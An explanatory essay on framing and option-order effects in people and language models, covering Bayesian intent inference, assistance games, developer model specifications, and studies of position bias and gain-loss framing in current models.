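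Kühberger regards prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, as the leading explanation of risky-choice framing, but he doubts that any single theory is complete. He cites a 2023 comparison of four models by Huizenga and colleagues, in which most people's decisions fitted a hybrid that combined ideas from several of them.

Other researchers question whether the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers everybody. In 1995 Kühberger found that the framing effect disappeared when the description of the sure programme mentioned both groups. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions*, attribute part of the effect to this kind of mismatch.

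David Mandel argued in 2014 that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". The sure programme then saves 200 people or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average, so the sure programme looks better. If "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will, the sure programme looks worse than the gamble. The gamble is hard to read this way, because either everyone lives or everyone dies. On Mandel's interpretation, people who switch programmes when the wording changes are responding sensibly to two different problems.

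McKenzie and colleagues reply that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where this reading isn't plausible because someone offered a sure gain of $240 doesn't normally think it might turn out to be more. They instead defend risky-choice framing by appealing to incomplete preferences, which can leave a person free to choose either programme.

### Do people think they made a mistake?

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people are typically puzzled when they see their own conflicting answers, and wish to be consistent. Researchers disagreed about whether the wordings were equivalent, so Kahneman and Tversky came to think that the people choosing should decide whether the differences justified different choices. This made those people's views important to their case, but Kahneman and Tversky reported no figures on them.

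In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked participants whether the two versions of the disease problem should be treated the same. Among those who had answered the versions differently, 69% said yes in one experiment, but only 47% did in another.

McKenzie and colleagues also gave people arguments on both sides. In one experiment, participants rated how lean some ground beef was after reading "85% lean" and again after reading "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When participants saw the two descriptions side by side, only 15% of all participants changed an answer. They then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 6.4 among people who had shown a framing effect and 3.3 among the others.

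All participants then read one argument for description invariance and one based on information leakage. Only 2% changed their ratings of the beef. The average reasonableness score rose to 6.6 among those who had shown the effect and to 4.4 among those who hadn't, so the arguments made people slightly more tolerant of inconsistency.

The results for the disease problem were similar. About 20% of participants showed a framing effect in their own answers. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated responding differently to the two framings as more reasonable (1.3) than the other participants did (0.1). Here the argument against invariance was that a hard problem can reasonably be seen from several perspectives. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had much influence. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

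McKenzie and colleagues take the idea behind these experiments from Paul Slovic and Tversky, who suggested that people should be more likely to accept a truly rational principle the better they understand it. Description invariance did poorly by that standard. But McKenzie and colleagues concede that the outcome may depend on how well each argument is written, and they note that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results in 2022 with another approach. People who have just given two different answers also have a motive to defend them, and their defence doesn't show what caused the answers. Someone could be swayed by the pleasant sound of "lean" and only afterwards find the argument from information leakage convincing.

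## How can one fixed goal give different answers to equivalent requests?

The human experiments don't show how often people respond to wording because of what they infer from it about the speaker. We can work out when an assistant should respond for that reason if its only goal is to serve the person asking. We apply the same rule as in the dice example and add a measure of how useful each answer would be.

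### The assistant's choice

Let w be the wording of a request, and let θ (theta) be something the requester might want. The assistant needs three quantities:

- P(θ), the prior: how likely it is that the requester wants θ, given everything the assistant knows apart from the wording;
- P(w | θ): how likely someone who wants θ is to word the request as w;
- U(a, θ): how valuable answer a is to someone who wants θ.

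Bayes' rule combines the first two into the posterior, P(θ | w), which is the probability that the requester wants θ given that she wrote w:

P(θ | w) = P(w | θ) × P(θ) / P(w)

Here P(w) is the overall probability of the wording, found by adding up P(w | θ) × P(θ) for everything she might want. The assistant then gives the answer with the highest expected value, averaged over what she might want:

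expected value of a after w = the sum, over every θ, of P(θ | w) × U(a, θ)

The assistant's goal is to maximize this number. U doesn't depend on the wording of a request, so rewording can change only how likely the requester is to want a particular thing, not how good an answer is for someone who wants it.

Suppose a user asks for help with either "Should I leave my job?" or "Should I keep my job?" The questions are equivalent in the sense that whatever settles one settles the other, with yes and no swapped. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that she leans towards leaving. People who lean that way write "leave" with probability 0.8, and people who don't write it with probability 0.3. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability that she leans towards leaving is then:

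- after "leave": (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73
- after "keep": (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.22

Suppose the assistant can help her plan an exit, help her improve the job she has, or do a little of each. A focused answer is worth 10 to her if it suits her and 2 if it doesn't, while the mixed answer is worth 7 either way.

| What the assistant knows | Probability she leans towards leaving | Plan an exit | Improve the job | Some of each |
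| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the wording | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **7.0** |
| She wrote "leave" | 0.73 | **7.8** | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| She wrote "keep" | 0.22 | 3.8 | **8.2** | 7.0 |

The best answer changes with the wording, although the goal and the values are the same in every row. An assistant that satisfied description invariance would have to give the same answer to both questions, and its best option would be the mixed answer, worth 7. An assistant that uses the wording gets 8.0 on average, so in this example invariance makes the assistant worse at serving its users.

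The wording is still no evidence about whether quitting would be wise. If her savings would last only two months, the assistant should tell her so whichever question she asks.

### Direction, size and disappearance

The direction in which the answer should shift depends on who uses each wording. Someone who is happy at work may never think to ask "Should I keep my job?", so the people who ask it could mostly be thinking of quitting. If people thinking of quitting used "keep" more often than people who want to stay, the assistant should treat "keep" as a sign that the user is thinking of quitting. An assistant that merely associated "keep" with staying would shift its answer in the wrong direction.

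The two wordings must also shift the assistant's estimate in opposite directions. In the example, 55% of users write "leave" and 45% write "keep", and the average of the two posteriors weighted by these shares is the prior of 0.5. If both questions made an assistant more confident that she wanted to leave, the wording alone could not justify both increases.

The wording matters less when the assistant already has strong evidence about what the user wants. Suppose the user has spent half an hour describing a better offer from another company, so the prior probability that she leans towards leaving is 0.95. The posterior is then 0.98 after "leave" and 0.84 after "keep", and planning an exit is the best answer in both cases. The odds that she leans towards leaving are still about nine times higher after "leave" than after "keep", but the probabilities differ by only 0.14, compared with 0.51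 when the prior was 0.5. With these numbers, the wording changes the best answer only if the prior is between about 0.18 and 0.85.

The assistant's beliefs change gradually with the evidence, but its answer switches abruptly when one option overtakes another. When two options are nearly tied, a small difference in wording can therefore produce a completely different answer. Even a large difference can leave the answer unchanged if it doesn't alter which option is ahead.

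The effect should disappear if the assistant knows that the wording was chosen by a coin flip, because the posterior then stays at the prior and the mixed answer is best for both questions. A language model might still respond to the wording, as Leong's students did when a computer picked the words. The effect should also disappear when one answer is best for everyone, for example if she asked how much notice her contract requires.

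There is some evidence that language models use context more when they know less. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 models to judge whether users' messages were safe under a stated policy. They treated the effect of extra information as an implicit Bayesian update and expected larger updates where a model had no firm belief already. One set of 194 messages used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. For messages in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the right explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the models already knew the terms.

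This resembles the case where the prior is 0.95, although the explanations gave facts about words and events, not hints about what anyone wanted. But when Alloula and colleagues changed the policy itself, for instance by stating that sexual content should not count as unsafe, the models mostly kept to the boundaries they had learned in training. An explicit policy is about the most direct evidence there can be of a requester's wishes, and it should outweigh almost any prior. So a model may give the same answer to two requests because it has good reason to be confident, or because it doesn't update when it should.

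### Where the speaker's probabilities come from

The job example uses assumed figures for how often each group writes "leave". Rational speech act models, a family of theories in linguistics and psychology, are meant to derive such figures from the idea that speakers choose words to help their listeners. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the approach in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012).

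A speaker has to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with a single word, and says "blue". The word fits both blue objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. In Frank and Goodman's model, speakers use a word more often the fewer objects it fits. Someone who means the blue circle says "blue" a third of the time, and someone who means the blue square says it half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A listener who initially thinks the two equally likely should therefore put the probability of the blue square at 0.6. Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which object a speaker meant, and the bets closely matched the model's predictions once it also accounted for how noticeable each object was.

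The listener infers which object the speaker means in the same way that the assistant infers what the user wants. But the basic version of the theory doesn't predict framing effects. "Half full" and "half empty" are true of the same glasses, so a speaker who cares only about narrowing down the possibilities has no reason to prefer either, and a listener learns nothing from the choice. To explain information leakage, the theory has to include another reason for the speaker's choice, such as the tendency to mention whatever stands out. Rational speech act models therefore support the form of the calculation, but they don't provide the figures for "leave" and "keep".

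Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that this approach suits language models better than theories in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. He thinks those theories make assumptions about human speakers that don't fit a system built to predict text, whereas rational speech act models describe an optimization problem. His argument is about which theory to use, and doesn't establish that language models interpret requests in a Bayesian way. He also warns of what he calls context frustration, in which a language model given more context understands it less well, whereas in the Bayesian model extra context should help on average.

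### Serving someone whose aims are unknown

AI researchers have studied this arrangement as an assistance game, an idea that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a prior over the possibilities and learns from what the person does. Its goal throughout is to maximize the person's reward. If it learns that she likes coffee, it should make her coffee, but it doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

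The job example is a very short assistance game in which she makes one move, the request, and the assistant makes the other, the answer. In a longer game, the assistant could first ask what she wants. If she answers truthfully, it can give the focused answer that suits her, worth 10. Its best immediate answer after "leave" is worth 7.8, so asking gains 2.2 and is worthwhile unless the time and annoyance to her outweigh that gain. When the prior is 0.95, the gain from asking falls to less than 0.2 after "leave" but is still about 1.2 after "keep", because that wording conflicts with what she said earlier.

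The person can adapt as well. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues show that she may do better by acting in a way that teaches the robot than by acting as she would alone. A user who notices that "leave" gets her an exit plan might start choosing the word when she wants one, and the word would then be stronger evidence that she does.

Assistance games show that an agent's behaviour can change while its goal stays fixed. They don't show that language models have such a goal, since developers don't build chatbots by solving these games. But developers do publish descriptions of how they want their models to treat a request.

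### What developers ask models to infer

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions, because instructions don't cover every situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the document that is close to the job question: a model that helps someone compare job offers can use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it.

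This also makes sense under the Bayesian model, because earlier conversation belongs in the prior and a wrong guess does less harm when the user can see the assumption behind it. If she can quickly redirect an answer that doesn't suit her, that answer might be worth 5 to her instead of 2. The expected value of planning an exit after "leave" would then rise from 7.8 to 8.6.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the new guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, consider other evidence of what the person wants, cover the different possibilities when a question is ambiguous, and ask when necessary. OpenAI rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model should not treat its prediction of what a user will decide as a decision she has already made. In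 the job example, 27% of the people who write "leave" don't lean towards leaving, so an assistant that drafted a resignation letter for everyone who used the word would often be wrong.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how one standing instruction can lead to different responses. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and then place the order if she confirms. If she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without checking, because a class party gives little reason to think she is acting on impulse.

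OpenAI also limits what a model may do with an inference. In another of Clubic's examples, a user who has described herself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give her the arguments on both sides unless she explicitly requests a partisan view. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the general rule that a model should not infer that a user wants a particular perspective merely from what it thinks she would like to hear. The rule applies even when the model is right about what she would like to hear, because U, the value of an answer, has to measure how well the answer serves her rather than how much it pleases her. If U measured approval, the same formula would favor sycophantic answers.

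Other rules limit which answers the model may give. If a user authorizes a model to spend up to $4,000 on a business trip, it must not spend more, even if it correctly infers that a more expensive trip would serve her better. A request may also involve more than one person's wishes, because a developer can build an application on the model and give it instructions that conflict with the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, discussing an earlier version of the Spec, explains that the model should then give priority to the letter and spirit of the instruction with more authority.

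Anthropic gives similar guidance in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on Claude's character. Anthropic wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to a person's underlying goals and unstated standards. Because Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the way of responding that would be best across all of them. This is nearly the expected value calculation in words. Anthropic suggests it mainly for requests that might be harmful, but the same reasoning applies to the job question, since the mix of people who write "leave" may differ from the mix who write "keep".

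Neither company's document is evidence of what its models do. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Interpreting a single word that hints at what a user wants is one of those cases.

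### What the calculation assumes

The reply to the argument against stable goals depends on two empirical assumptions. The first is that people who want different things systematically word their requests differently. The studies of human speakers make this plausible in general, but not for every pair of wordings.

The other is that the language model has learned the habit correctly. It has had the opportunity to do so, because its training data contain many questions whose writers go on to explain what they want. But people may not write to a chatbot as they write to friends or on a forum, and someone writing in a second language may choose "keep" because it was the first word that came to mind.

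The assistant can choose a worse answer if it misjudges how wording relates to what users want. Suppose the true probabilities of writing "leave" are 0.55 for people who lean towards leaving and 0.45 for people who don't, but the assistant assumes 0.8 and 0.3. When a user writes "leave", it will help them plan an exit, which has a true expected value of 6.4, although the mixed answer would have been worth 7. The assistant's goal hasn't changed, but it is wrong about its users, and its behaviour could look just like surface bias.

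The account assumes only that a language model behaves roughly as if it explicitly performed these calculations. This makes the account very flexible, because for almost any change of answer, someone could invent habits and values that would make the change rational. The account becomes a testable explanation only if researchers first measure how people with different aims word their requests, and only then look at the model's answers.

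## What does it mean when the order of the options changes the answer?

A user has job offers in Leeds and Bristol and asks an assistant which to accept. The assistant recommends Leeds when she writes "Leeds or Bristol?" and Bristol when she writes "Bristol or Leeds?" There are three possible reasons:

- People tend to list the option they favour first, and the assistant uses the order as evidence of what she wants.
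- The assistant has a surface bias towards a position or a label, such as whatever comes first or whatever has the letter A.
- The assistant finds the offers almost equally good, and position settles the matter.

Near-indifference can't fully explain why an assistant picks the first option each time, because an indifferent assistant could just as well choose at random. The consistency could come from either a surface bias or a weak inference about the user.

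### Do people put their favourite first?

The experiments on human framing measured which words speakers chose, not the order in which they listed options, so they don't show that order reveals a preference. Sher and McKenzie's idea that speakers mention whatever stands out to them makes such a link plausible, since a favoured option may come to mind first. But people also list options alphabetically, or in the order they heard about them, and some save the favourite for last, as in "Should I take the Leeds job, or just stay where I am?" Until someone measures how people with known preferences order their options, we don't know how strongly order indicates a preference, or whether the favourite is more likely to come first or last.

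We can still work out how strong the habit would need to be. Suppose the assistant initially thinks the user is equally likely to prefer either offer, and people list their favourite first 70% of the time. As in the earlier job example, a recommendation is worth 10 if it suits the user and 2 if it doesn't. Recommending the first offer is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 6 for an assistant that ignores the order. If the assistant has to pick one offer, it has a reason to pick the first even if people list their favourite first only 51% of the time. If it can also give a balanced comparison, worth 7 whichever offer the user prefers, the order should change its answer only when that figure is above 62.5%. So an assistant that uses order sensibly should respond to it more when it has to choose than when it can give a balanced comparison.

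### Position bias in current models

Intent inference is a poor explanation when a question has a correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used questions of this kind from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and compared the scores. These are the gaps, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for four of their eight models, from the smallest to two of the largest:

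| Model | Answers at once | Sees five examples first | Reasons step by step | Step by step, with five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models generally do better, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt usually helps, but neither rule is reliable. GPT-5.2's largest gap came when it reasoned step by step after seeing examples. The gap also depends on the language. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step without examples, its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, whereas DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages.

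The examples can make things much worse, as they did for Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues point out that the correct answers in the examples may not be evenly spread across the letters. A model could then infer that some letters are more likely to be correct, even though this doesn't help it answer the next question. So some of what looks like a built-in bias may be a response to information in the prompt.

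Li and colleagues also conclude that "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have almost no position bias. They tested this only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and V4 already had little bias left when it reasoned step by step without thinking mode.

With four options labelled A to D, it is hard to know whether a model favours the first position or the letter A. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separates the two in tests with up to 160 options. Most models concentrated their choices near the front of the list, even when the numbering ran backwards. This suggests that the order mattered more than the labels.

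Training may contribute to the bias. Developers often train language models using scores from reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in every reward model it tested, with deviations of 2 to 28% across answer positions. A language model trained on those scores could learn the same bias.

### Close choices

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) had already suspected that position matters most when a model is unsure. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, they tested GPT-4 and an older model, InstructGPT, looking for the orders that helped and hurt the model most on each question. The gap between the best and worst scores ranged from about 13 to 75 points. It was 13 points even on a set of logic problems where GPT-4 normally scored 92%. These numbers aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who moved the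 correct answer to the same place in every question. Looking for the worst order for each question produces a larger gap even if the model is no more biased.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that a model first narrows the options to two or three, and that their position then determines which one it picks. For example, one of their order-sensitive questions asks what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and the options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. That figure would be more informative with the rate for questions where order made no difference.

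Similar evidence comes from questions without a correct answer. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. The effect of order varied with the time horizon in the prompt, and for Claude models it peaked at horizons of 20 to 50 years. A constant bias towards one position would produce this pattern if the models were closest to indifferent between the options at those horizons, but the pattern alone doesn't show that they were.

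### Averaging over both orders

Researchers who measure a model's preferences usually show each pair of options in both orders and average the results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering*, which argues that language models develop coherent values as they get larger. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required an answer of A or B. They asked about each pair in both orders, ten times per order in most experiments, and pooled the answers.

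From the pooled answers they estimated an average utility μ (mu) and a spread σ (sigma) for each outcome. Their model predicts that the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50%. So when the pooled answers split evenly, the formula treats the two outcomes as equally good.

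But different patterns of answers can have the same average:

| Option A chosen when listed first | Option A chosen when listed second | Average | Position effect either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 98% | 18% | 58% | 40 points |

In the first row, the model nearly always picks whichever option comes first. In the second, it chooses about evenly between the options in either order. Both look like indifference after averaging. In the third row, the model prefers option A in both orders, and position makes that preference 15 points stronger or weaker. Reporting the position effect along with the average would distinguish these cases.

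The last row comes from an example in *AI-AI Bias* (2024). Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% of cases chooses option A 90% of the time. Averaged over both orders, it chooses A only 58% of the time, well below the 90% when content matters. If position instead multiplied the odds of choosing an option by a fixed amount, the same answers would imply a preference of about 77%. We therefore can't infer the strength of a preference from the average unless we know how position affects the choice.

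### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* argued that order effects showed the models' preferences were weak at best and dominated by simple heuristics. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that models use "always pick A" or "always pick B" to express indifference when they have to choose. Their main example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. It always took the car over $1,000 and always took $10,000 over the car, but when the sum was $3,000 it answered "A" whichever option came first.

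This is good evidence that GPT-4o has preferences that show when the options differ enough. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000. Suppose GPT-4o valued the car at $3,500, but valued either option $1,000 more when it came first. It would give the same answers that Mazeika and colleagues report, even though it slightly preferred the car to $3,000.

They also found that their utility models predicted new choices better when they averaged over both orders, and they call this strong evidence for the indifference reading. But averaging would also improve predictions if position were a surface bias that pushed every choice the same way, because the bias would cancel out. The better predictions therefore justify averaging, but they don't show what caused the order effect.

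Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested whether order effects hide real preferences. They asked three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to choose between paint colours for a child's room, and sorted the colours into four levels of quality. At temperature zero, position decided at least 98% of the choices in each of the 12 combinations of model and quality level. Averaging these choices would suggest that the models were indifferent in every combination.

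Yin and colleagues then raised the temperature to 1, which makes answers more random. If a model slightly prefers one colour, this randomness should override the effect of position more often in that colour's favour. They found a significant preference for one colour across both orders in eight of the 12 combinations. They call such a preference fragile because changing the order can reverse it. The results for the other four combinations are consistent with indifference.

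They also warn that averaging doesn't reliably correct for position. But their own method averages over both orders, so the warning applies most clearly at temperature zero. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1, so they may have picked up some fragile preferences.

The direction of the effect also depended on quality, with the models favouring the first colour when both were good and the second when both were poor. This counts against a habit of always choosing the first option. It doesn't fit intent inference very well either, since people have no obvious reason to list their favourite first among good colours and last among bad ones.

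Khan and colleagues criticize *Utility Engineering* for forcing the model to choose. In response to that study's finding that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries unequally, they compared each pair of countries in both orders. A ranking remained after averaging over order, but it disappeared once the model could say "No preference". They averaged ratings instead of estimating utilities, so this wasn't an exact replication. The neutral answer could also be something the model has learned to say about human lives, rather than a better measure of how it would choose.

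Neutral answers are common on other subjects too. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and included "equal preference" and "depends" as options, the models chose one of these two in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But a model that answers "depends" may need more information or have incomplete preferences, which is different from finding two options equally good.

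### Who put the list in order?

In the Leeds and Bristol example, an assistant that always recommends the first offer would choose Leeds whenever it comes first and never when it comes second. Its average would be 50%, from which a researcher might conclude that the assistant is indifferent or biased. But if people list their favourite first 70% of the time, the assistant is using the order correctly, and making it ignore the order would reduce the value of its recommendation from 7.6 to 6. In that case, averaging removes a legitimate response to the order along with any bias.

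Whether this matters depends partly on the research question. Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world the model itself would prefer, so they had good reason to remove anything it might infer about the asker. Someone studying how well a model serves its users would want to measure those inferences too. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) make a similar choice in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They average over paraphrases and swapped options, but not over different ways of presenting a conflict, such as a short question and a simulated mailbox, because doing so would erase the differences they want to study.

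When software shuffles a list, the order carries no information about the person asking. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose among 200 constraints for a story, and shuffled the constraints again for each of 8,820 runs. Any effect of position here is noise, and randomizing the order is a sensible way to keep it from favouring particular constraints.

Order can also be informative when software produces it. A search engine is designed to put the most relevant results first, so a model has some reason to give them more weight, even though the user didn't choose the order. Li and colleagues removed that reason in another test by placing the one useful document at different positions among 20. Most models did better when it was near the beginning or the end than in the middle. This seems to be a limit on how well they find information, since the document's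 position didn't change what the user was asking.

An assistant often can't tell whether a user typed a list from memory or pasted it from a website. If half of all lists come in random order, and people put their favourite first in 70% of the other half, the first option is the favourite only 60% of the time. Recommending it is then worth 6.8, so the balanced comparison, worth 7, becomes the better answer whichever option comes first.

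## How do language models respond to equivalent wordings?

Research on human speakers gives an assistant more reason to draw inferences from a user's wording than from the order of a list. But support for inferences from wording is weakest when the choice is between a sure thing and a gamble, because nobody has established what a speaker reveals by describing both options as gains or both as losses. Several of the main experiments on language models use this kind of choice.

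### Saving 200 or losing 400

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* used the numbers from the disease problem in four scenarios, which put 600 people, 600 units of town equipment, 600 hectares of forest or $600,000 at risk. In each scenario, a safe option saved one third for certain, and a risky option saved everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. The position of the safe option varied at random, so option order can't explain the results.

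In some runs, the model could also open some of seven information cards, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case, before choosing. The limit was two, three or four cards, depending on the run. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
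| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed a large framing effect in the same direction as people. Each figure comes from about 120 runs per wording, so random variation can't explain gaps of this size. Intent inference could explain the direction if people who favour the safe option tend to describe both options as gains. Sher and McKenzie's committee experiment is only weak evidence that they do. However, in the outbreak scenario the model had to choose a programme itself, so it wasn't advising anyone whose preference it might have inferred.

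The smaller gaps with cards are not clear evidence for inference, although inference would make wording matter less to a model that has other information. The cards described the options but not what the requester wanted, and most of their details counted against the gamble. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so extra reasons to avoid the gamble could raise only the figure for loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. The researchers add that the prompt without cards had a different format, which may account for part of the drop.

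GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to explain. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option in 60% of runs when it could open two cards, but in only 34% when it could open four. If the model used the wording to fill in missing information, there is no obvious reason why it would rely on the wording more after reading more, especially when most of what it read favoured the safe option.

### Reasoning and arithmetic

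The researchers had all six models answer without writing out any reasoning first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people and found that reasoning makes a large difference. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff and were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive to framing, more so than the human participants. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was responsible for the difference.

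But the two frames in this study describe different outcomes. In one pair, the gain version offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500, and the loss version replaces these gains with losses of the same size. The gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average should take the gamble in the gain version and the certain loss in the loss version. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it switches this way. Their result shows that reasoning models are good at comparing expected values, but not that they would respond the same way to equivalent wordings such as "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die".

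Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found that models that reasoned at length were, as a group, neither more nor less susceptible to framing than the others. He tested five models, including the reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode, on scenarios about business, careers, sport and international disputes. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderate and a high-risk option with the same expected value.

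The largest effect came from a scenario about a coach with two minutes left in a championship game. The models chose the riskiest tactic less than 1% of the time in the gain version, where the score was tied, and 86% of the time in the loss version, where the team was 15 points behind. Here too the facts differ between the versions. The losing coach has a good reason to gamble, because a guaranteed half-point won't save the game. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason in an answer that Payne quotes.

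The effect went the other way in the career scenario. All five models chose the safe option more often under loss wording, 87% of the time compared with 42% under gain wording. Inference about what the user wants could explain this, since someone who describes their career in terms of threats may want security above all. But nobody measured how people with different aims describe their careers, so this explanation is a guess made to fit the result.

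Payne then rewrote the problem in mathematical notation for GPT-4o and o3. Both models called the options equally good every time, whether the notation expressed gains or losses, and he concluded that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. But the comparison can't show how the language causes the bias, because removing the words also removed the story, the score and anything a speaker's phrasing might reveal. In the reasoning Payne quotes, o3 also assumes that value is directly proportional to points, which makes options with the same expected value equally good. The effect would therefore disappear whether the models had been inferring a requester's wishes, copying human habits or responding sensibly to the facts of the story.

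### A chance of success or a chance of failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, used wordings much closer to equivalent. They wrote 240 scenarios in which someone is considering a serious step, such as a medical treatment, an investment or a legal claim. One version of each prompt gave the chance of a favourable outcome, for example 60%, and the other gave the chance of not achieving it, 40%. Two people checked every scenario to make sure nothing else of substance had changed.

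Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of comparisons, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. At least 92% of the changes were a single step towards "no" under loss wording, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". In a smaller test with repeated runs, answers differed considerably more between the two wordings than between runs of the same wording.

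Framing also affected reasoning models. GPT-5 changed its answer in 33.4% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing, did so in 32.6%. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Calculating an expected payoff shows which gamble is better on average, but not whether a 60% chance of success is good enough for a particular person.

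Research on people also gives the intent reading more support here. Sher and McKenzie's participants tended to give a research team's success rate when they thought well of the team, so a user who writes about the chance of not succeeding may be more reluctant to go ahead. If a model took the wording as weak evidence of reluctance, we would expect small shifts towards "no" and very few reversals, which is what Zhang and colleagues found.

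The models also rated the same action as riskier under loss wording, by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Human raters who didn't know which wording the model had seen thought that its answers presented more risk under loss wording (3.51 on average) than under gain wording (3.24). A user's reluctance is a reason to give different advice, but it doesn't make failure more likely, so a model that had inferred only reluctance could have advised against the action without changing its risk rating. The higher ratings are easier to explain if talk of failure simply makes an action sound worse, which is how the associative account explains the effect of "25% fat".

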